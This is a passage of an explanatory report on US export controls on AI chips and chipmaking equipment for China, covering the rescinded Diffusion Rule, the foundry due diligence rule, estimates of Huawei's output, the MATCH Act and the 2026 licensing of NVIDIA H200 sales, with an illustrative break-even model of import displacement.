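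The second purpose is harder to defend to the countries concerned, because the rule would have limited what Poland or India could build even if no chip ever reached China. According to Kharon, the Trump administration's BIS complained that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS also called it too complex and bureaucratic. Other critics feared that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up with American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

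Whether competitors could have done so depends on how soon they could supply comparable chips in volume. None could in early 2025, so a middle-tier country that resented the cap had few alternatives. But countries plan data centres years ahead, and a cap gives them a reason to encourage another supplier. William Reinsch had made a similar prediction about supercomputers. The Diffusion Rule did not last long enough to show whether its cap would have had this effect.

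Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, Reed Smith (2025) reported. GAO later accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final decision. But it concluded that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to Pillsbury. Agencies have to send such rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not done so.

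The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), BIS removed the tiers, most of the licence exceptions and the entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. A listed chip from Taiwan can therefore fall under US law wherever it is going, though it needs a licence only for some destinations. BIS also kept an exception that lets private companies outside China and the other embargoed countries move chips and designs between factories during production.

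The same rule again restricts sales to some friendly countries. BIS restored the licence requirement for the countries it had added in 2023 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying American-owned companies in those five countries need no licence, but the exporter has to report them. BIS now chooses which countries to control by how likely their chips are to end up in China, and it no longer ranks every country.

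## Controls on China's ability to make AI chips

Chinese companies can design AI chips, and Chinese data centres run them in large numbers. Manufacturing is the weak point, because most steps depend on machines, software or parts from a few other countries. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted these inputs as well as the chips, so a Chinese company that cannot buy an NVIDIA chip also struggles to get an equivalent made in China.

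### From design software to the finished package

Engineers use specialised software to lay out and check the billions of transistors in a chip. Synopsys, Cadence and a division of Siemens dominate this market, and all three develop much of their software in the United States. Chinese suppliers make software for parts of the work. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said in 2023 that it and its partners had tools for 14-nanometre and older chips. (Nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean more closely packed transistors.) BIS controls software for designing gate-all-around transistors, a newer type that Chinese factories do not yet mass-produce. In May 2025 BIS told the software companies by letter that they needed licences to export to China, but it withdrew the letters in early July. Chinese designers can therefore still use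 foreign software for most of their current work.

Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The US control list estimates the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure:

feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that BIS sets at 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula gives about 36 nanometres for these "immersion" machines, which is below the list's limit of 45. With BIS's earlier K of 0.35, it would have given 50, and the entry would not have covered them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the formula gives about 10 nanometres for them.

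The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), instead prints fine patterns in several passes on imported immersion machines. Each pass adds cost, and the passes must line up. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore also considers a machine's overlay, the error in aligning one layer with another, when deciding which machines to control.

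China's own lithography machines are far behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The research group Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to succeed only after 2030.

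Other tools deposit thin layers of material, etch them away, clean the silicon and inspect the result. The Chinese companies Naura and AMEC make competitive machines for some of these steps, especially etching. Chinese toolmakers are particularly weak in inspection, and Chinese factories still buy many of their most sophisticated tools from American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron. BIS lists the more advanced versions of these tools in 3B001 and related entries.

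SMIC and TSMC are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for NVIDIA's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that analysts who took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found continued progress in density but a large gap in efficiency. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

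SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. In a simple model, the share of good dies, or yield, is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

If there were 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 30 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies. These are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. Actual yields are secret, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's had doubled in a year to nearly 40 per cent.

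An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's CXMT is only now starting to mass-produce HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. In December 2024 BIS added entry 3A090.c, which covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. HBM2E, a type from around 2020, moves about 4, so the entry covers essentially all HBM on the market.

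In the last step, a packaging company mounts the processor and memory on a shared piece of silicon with very fine wiring. US rules bar Huawei from TSMC's advanced packaging lines as well as its best manufacturing processes, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies can do this kind of packaging themselves, and Huawei is relying on it. Huawei's 2028 chip is supposed to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

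### Tool entries, end uses and people

A list of tools cannot separate advanced chipmaking from the rest, because a factory can use many of the same machines for a 28-nanometre car chip and a 7-nanometre AI chip. BIS therefore added an end-use control in October 2022. Its target is the "advanced-node" factory, which makes one of the following:

- processors with non-planar transistors, or with a process of 16/14 nanometres or smaller;
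- flash memory with at least 128 layers;
- working memory (DRAM) beyond a set density, which BIS first defined by the spacing of its circuits and later by the size of its cells.

A supplier needs a licence to send almost any item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a factory in China if it knows the item will help make advanced chips there. This applies even to a pump that is not on any control list. The same pump needs no licence if it goes to a factory that makes only older types of chip. The rule therefore spares ordinary chipmaking, but the supplier has to know what happens inside a customer's building, and a chipmaker can move equipment next door after delivery.

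BIS also restricted sales of parts for chipmaking tools. A Chinese toolmaker may be able to design an etching machine but still need foreign valves, lasers or control electronics to build it. Without a further rule, American companies could have supplied these parts even though they were not allowed to sell the finished machines. Sellers therefore need a licence for items on the control list if they know that a Chinese company will use the items to develop or produce chipmaking tools.

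The October 2022 rule also required "U.S. persons", including American citizens and permanent residents, to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before helping advanced Chinese factories obtain or service equipment, even equipment with no American content. Within days, American suppliers pulled staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. BIS later exempted most Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so the rule now mainly stops Americans from working directly for Chinese chipmakers.

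If only the United States had imposed controls, Chinese factories could still have bought equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines that September. In October the United States claimed authority over two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models in September 2024.

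In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) created new foreign direct product rules to "impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to make advanced-node chips. The rules cover many foreign-made tools that contain American technology, which is often just a chip. But BIS exempted tools from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that it trusted to run their own controls. A toolmaker in Singapore or South Korea can therefore need an American licence to sell to China when a Dutch competitor needs only a Dutch one.

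### Servicing and spare parts

SMIC uses ASML's lithography machines, but no Chinese company can make an equivalent, so SMIC depends on ASML for new machines much as a Chinese data centre depends on NVIDIA for new chips. SMIC also depends on ASML for maintenance. The machines' lenses, lasers and moving stages must stay aligned to within a few nanometres, and their parts wear out. ASML's engineers replace worn parts, recalibrate the machines and update their software. An AI chip has no moving parts and may run for years without help from NVIDIA, so withholding service harms a chip factory much more than a data centre.

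Servicing controls also cover machines that a factory already owns. A ban on new sales only limits how fast the factory can expand, but if a government also stops parts and repairs, existing production will start to decline as machines break down. It is uncertain how fast this would happen at SMIC, since Chinese factories have had years to stockpile parts and train their own technicians, and they can strip some machines to repair others.

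Stockpiling weakens all of these controls. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, while its chipmakers were buying equipment ahead of tighter rules. They had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory by the time the December 2024 control took effect, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips.

### Chinese designs from foreign foundries

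Huawei could design competitive chips before the 2022 rules, but it relied on TSMC to make them. The United States cut off that supply in 2020, using a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei. Other Chinese designers could still order from TSMC as long as their chips stayed below the thresholds for AI chips.

A foundry sees a chip's layout but may not know who will eventually use the chip. In October 2023, BIS published new red flags and due diligence requirements to help foundries spot restricted Chinese designs, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. These measures were not enough, and in 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a die made by TSMC. TSMC traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but Huawei had already received very large numbers of the dies.

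BIS then reversed the burden of proof in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports a processor made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or smaller, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a. The exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways:

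1. The designer has "approved" or "authorised" status with BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same.

The transistor count is useful because a foundry can check it without trusting the customer, by multiplying the area of the silicon by the transistor density of the process. TSMC's process fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, so a chip reaches 30 billion at about 134 square millimetres. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion. The count covers all the processor dies in a package, so splitting a design into several dies in the same package doesn't lower it, though selling them as separate small chips might.

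Authorised status is temporary and comes with extra checks and quarterly reports. ArentFox Schiff explained that, after a cut-off date, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from when it applies for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the cut-off date from April to 31 December 2026.

The November 2026 rule on remote access removed the second and third routes for some designers. According to the Korean press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026), a designer can no longer use them if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if it is in one of the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, that the rule added to the licence requirement for AI chips. Such a designer can overcome the presumption only through its own status. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell firms in South-East Asia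 that order AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

The change seems to affect much more than AI. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has about 19 billion transistors and would have easily met the old transistor limit. Because Xiaomi is Chinese, TSMC would now have to presume that a similar new chip is meant for data centres. Small designers in Singapore or Malaysia face the same problem even if they have no connection to China, and many of them relied on the packaging route because they had never obtained approved status.

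### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. It worked out the 2026 figure mainly from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
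| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Much of the earlier output relied even more on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so counts of Huawei's past sales greatly overstate what China could make alone. SMIC will likely make far more of the dies for the 950.

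By the same estimates, NVIDIA will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each much faster than Huawei's. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's about 23 million. Huawei's output is thus less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, or 6 per cent at the optimistic end of the range. This measure probably overstates Huawei's position because it leaves out software and memory. Huawei's software is less mature, and the 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor choice for some work.

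Analysts disagree about what limits production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identifies HBM as the bottleneck, and Epoch AI agrees. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to SMIC's factory capacity. The bottleneck probably depends on the company. Huawei works closely with SMIC, so it can run short of HBM first, while a smaller designer may get too little factory time to need much HBM.

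Epoch AI's forecast compares how much usable HBM Huawei and NVIDIA each have and how much computing power they get from each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, NVIDIA would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for an overall gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 those factors would be 11 and 9, or about 100 overall, because Chinese memory production would have grown greatly but NVIDIA's chips would have pulled further ahead. A much larger expansion of Chinese memory production could let Huawei make between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still far fewer than NVIDIA is likely to make in 2028.

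These figures come from a model with many uncertain inputs, such as smuggling and unpublished factory yields. But the gap is so large that Huawei would still be far behind if the figures were off by a factor of three. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concluded that Huawei would probably stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei is more optimistic and says it will make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without the most advanced equipment, by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding (Fortune, 2026). TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028.

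Satellite images provide a partial check on what China has installed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from its rooftop cooling equipment, and used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match the Huawei site.

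The comparison is better evidence about China's use of AI chips than about its production of them, because nearly all the chips at the site are 910Cs, many of which probably contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. The largest data centre is also only a rough guide to a country's total, since a country could spread its chips over many medium-sized sites.

Chinese AI companies have started to use Huawei's newer chips to serve models to users. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving a finished model is easier than training one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips but failed to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to NVIDIA chips.

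### Slower production or faster substitution

People who think the controls have worked can point to the steps in chipmaking where China is furthest behind. China has no EUV machines, so SMIC has had to use a more expensive process to make 7-nanometre chips. China also has too little HBM, and its most successful AI chip so far relied on foreign dies.

Critics point to the growth of China's chip industry under the controls. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's profit more than doubled from a year earlier and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) called the shift to domestic chips irreversible. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of memory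 and that Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. SMIC's results are also weak evidence about advanced chips. The company attributed its unexpectedly strong quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Factories can make most of these with older processes that the controls do not restrict.

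The controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they had struggled to win, which is better evidence for the critics. A Chinese factory that could buy the best American etching machine had little reason to risk its production on a local one, and an AI company that could buy NVIDIA chips had little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay well behind, but thinks the extra use of its chips could help it improve its software faster.

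But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan, which set targets for self-sufficiency, the next year. The government also pushes companies towards local suppliers even when foreign ones are available. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Some of the growth since 2022 would therefore have happened without controls, but nobody can observe how much.

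A useful test would compare tools that foreign companies can still sell to China with tools they can't. If Chinese suppliers gained market share equally fast in both groups, Beijing's policy would be a more likely cause than the controls. The test would be imperfect, because buyers who expect wider controls may switch to Chinese tools before they have to.

The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. A control can reduce the number of chips China makes in 2026 while increasing its spending on factories for 2035. The evidence for the first effect is fairly strong. The second is plausible, but China has made slow progress in lithography and HBM despite spending heavily on them, so greater effort may not bring success soon. The value of the delay depends on what American companies do with their lead.

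### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would tighten the controls on tools and servicing. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries. The Netherlands and Japan would no longer decide for themselves what to restrict.

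The bill targets immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The United States has some means of enforcing such a rule because an ASML subsidiary in California makes the machines' light sources.

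Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress moved in July 2026 to put three export control measures on China into the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act was still pending in early December. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the link to the defence bill had made the act much more likely to pass soon, and that his main priority was to have it removed.

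Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls had no leakage. Even if they have none, the case for the bill also concerns machines that Europe's controls allow ASML to sell and service.

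The servicing provision would probably restrict SMIC's chipmaking more than the sales ban in the first few years, since SMIC already owns the machines it uses for its 7-nanometre chips. It is also harder to reverse, because SMIC's technicians would have to learn to manage without ASML.

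## The 2026 decision to license H200 chip sales to China

The US controls led some customers who would rather have bought from NVIDIA to buy from Huawei. In January 2026 the United States partly changed course by offering Chinese companies licences for the H200, an older but still powerful NVIDIA chip, while still withholding newer chips and the machines to make them. Supporters claimed that selling a product to a country can delay that country's own production of it, because a country that can import good products has less reason to build factories. On this view, the United States would let China use more computing power now in exchange for a longer lead in making chips.

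### From the H20 to the H200

The policy began with the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. In April 2025, the US government required a licence to export it, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. NVIDIA took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

The government reversed itself that summer. NVIDIA applied to resume H20 sales and said officials had promised to grant the licences promptly, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales.

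Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the reasoning on television in July. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but not its best chips. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators responded by discouraging purchases of the H20, the weaker chip the United States had offered before the H200. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

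In December 2025, Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the sales revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is almost seven times as fast as the H20 by total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure in the US export control listing for chips.

Many in Congress disliked the plan. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). In January, his committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 after adding a two-year ban on sales of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of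 committee* (2026).

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips, including the H200, to China and Macau. The H200 stayed on the control list. Officials previously applied a presumption of denial, which meant they refused an application unless the applicant persuaded them to make an exception. They now review applications case by case without that presumption, though they can still refuse them.

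To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The makers' specifications give these figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the ceiling on total processing performance (TPP) just above the level of AMD's MI325X. The rule also limits memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover.

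The applicant must also make nine certifications. One requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. A strict official could use the capacity condition to refuse licenses for almost any newly made H200, since TSMC makes Blackwell chips with a closely related process. A more lenient official would accept the exporter's word that it has capacity to spare.

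Exporters must also certify that their exports of a chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50 per cent of what they have shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS describes this limit in numbers of chips, while the regulation sets it in combined TPP, but the two are equivalent for identical chips. If NVIDIA had shipped two million H200s for use in the United States, it could export up to one million to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China would have no US shipments, so its quota would be zero.

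The cap counts US sales since the chip's launch, so an older model can have a large quota as soon as licensing begins. It also limits China's share of one product, not its share of all computing power. As American buyers move to newer chips, the H200 quota will stop growing, and China could use its full quota and still fall further behind in computing power.

For every shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample in the United States to check that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the sale. Testing should catch mislabelled chips, but it cannot show who will use the chips after delivery.

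BIS relies on checks on the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses and describe the security of the building that will house them. It must also obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees.

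Much of this information comes from the buyer, a weakness that the supercomputer controls of the 1990s also had. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications. But the New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm with an empty office to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Both reports suggest that the checks were weaker in practice than in the written rules, though neither proves that anyone misused a chip.

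### Shipments through the United States and the tariff

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and an application to export it directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, NVIDIA has to bring the chips into the United States first.

BIS gives no reason in the rule for sending the chips through the United States. The detour lets the laboratory test them on American soil and lets the government charge a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, though the rule does not mention the tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of the detour. This is plausible because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports.

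BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so a company like Alibaba could get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This is odd if the main worry is what Chinese companies do with the chips, because American officials can probably inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

### Revenue, software and demand

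The commercial case for selling is that revenue from China helps American companies pay for research on their next chips, and that Huawei would otherwise get the money. Jensen Huang, who led NVIDIA until November 2026, was its best-known advocate. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

The sums have been small so far. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. The tariff on these sales would have raised at most about $600 million. NVIDIA also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, which suggests that it had enough money for research.

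A more open market could be worth far more. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell in the first six months would bring in about $100 billion. But these sales would add to NVIDIA's revenue only if it has chips to spare. If TSMC's factories are full, each chip made for China replaces one that NVIDIA could have sold elsewhere.

Lutnick's remark about addiction concerned software. Most AI developers use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese developers keep using NVIDIA chips, they keep building tools for CUDA, and Huawei's software gets less use and improves more slowly. This argument seems right but incomplete, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips supports it.

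But depending on American chips worries Chinese buyers because it gives Washington leverage over them. The H20 licence requirement had shown them how suddenly Washington could cut off a chip. A company that expects this to happen again has a reason to keep some of its work on Huawei chips, even if they are worse. The largest AI companies can also afford the engineers to support both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

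David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the argument about production most directly. He wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei by selling older chips to China. If Huawei loses orders, it earns less and has less reason to expand, and its suppliers get less practice. Chinese toolmakers gained customers when the United States restricted foreign tools, so they could presumably lose some if it relaxed those restrictions.

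Huawei has not been short of orders. Its output depends on how much advanced memory it can get and how many chips SMIC can make. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued for keeping the controls because Huawei could not catch up with NVIDIA.

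Mast also thinks production depends more on tools than on demand. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), he argued that without foreign machines China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. If he is right, the United States can slow China's production by withholding machines, without also selling it chips.

### More computing power now

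Opponents of the sales mainly object that China gets the computing power immediately. Lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January 2026 hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that more American chips could greatly advance China's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

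In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast said that AI helps to improve other AI, so a lead tends to grow. A chip delivered in 2026 would then be worth more to China than one its own factories deliver in 2032.

Supporters can reply that Chinese companies already get American chips from smugglers and rent others abroad. A licensed H200 may partly replace a smuggled or rented chip, and its sale comes with conditions. The volume cap also lets American companies keep more H200s than they send to China. These factors make the sales less harmful, but they do not show that the sales delay Chinese production.

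The other objection is that Beijing will pay for domestic chips whatever Washington does. It was funding chip factories long before 2022, and it can replace lost revenue with subsidies or order companies to buy local chips. But subsidies do not fully replace customers, because engineers improve a chip partly by learning where it fails in real use, and a factory that relies on state orders may get less of that feedback.

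### An illustrative break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much displacement there must be for the argument for selling to hold. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what would happen in China.

Suppose the seller delivers M chips a year, and each one displaces a share s of an equally powerful domestic chip in the same year. The buyer's computing power then changes each year by

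M − sM = (1 − s)M

This is positive whenever s is below 1. If every two imported chips displace one domestic chip, the buyer still gains one. If displacement is limited to a single year, the buyer ends up with fewer chips only if each import displaces more than one domestic chip, which is hard to believe.

The argument works better if the effect lasts. A lost order may stop a company from building production lines that would have run for years. Suppose, then, that each chip sold reduces domestic output by s chips in every later year. By year t, the seller has already made t − 1 years of sales, so the change in the buyer's supply that year is

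M − sM(t − 1)

The buyer receives fewer chips than it would have without sales once t exceeds 1 + 1/s, and has received fewer in total once t exceeds 1 + 2/s. Neither condition depends on M, so selling more chips makes the gains and losses larger but does not change when they occur.

| Displacement, s | First year with fewer new chips | First year with fewer chips in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 22 |
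| 0.25 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |

With sales of 100,000 chips a year and s = 0.25, the buyer gains 100,000 chips in the first year, 75,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third. Its total advantage peaks at 250,000 chips, falls to zero by the end of year 9 and becomes a loss in year 10. If old chips wear out or become obsolete after five years, the loss begins in year 8.

State funding pushes these dates back. If subsidies offset 60 per cent of the displacement, s would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, and the buyer would stay ahead until year 22. If they offset all of it, the buyer would never fall behind.

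The seller could also sell for a few years and then stop. In the example with s = 0.25, if it stops after year 5, the buyer loses 125,000 chips a year and its cumulative total falls behind by year 8 instead of year 10. This assumes the buyer doesn't rebuild its industry after the cut-off. A cautious buyer would try to avoid this outcome by limiting its purchases from the start.

The case for selling therefore depends on the displacement lasting, the government not compensating for it, and the seller accepting several years in which the buyer is better off. If early computing power also helps produce better AI, as Mast argued, the buyer may keep its advantage even after its chip count falls behind.

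### Licences and deliveries

BIS approved licences for 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested. Chairman Brian Mast published the records in November in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Most H200s would count as one H100 each by total processing performance (TPP), so the approved chips had at least as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. If all the approved chips had been delivered, China would have had roughly twice as much computing power from them and Huawei's chips combined as from Huawei's expected production alone.

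The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), McGuire called it astonishing that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The percentage is right for approvals but not for deliveries, because the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

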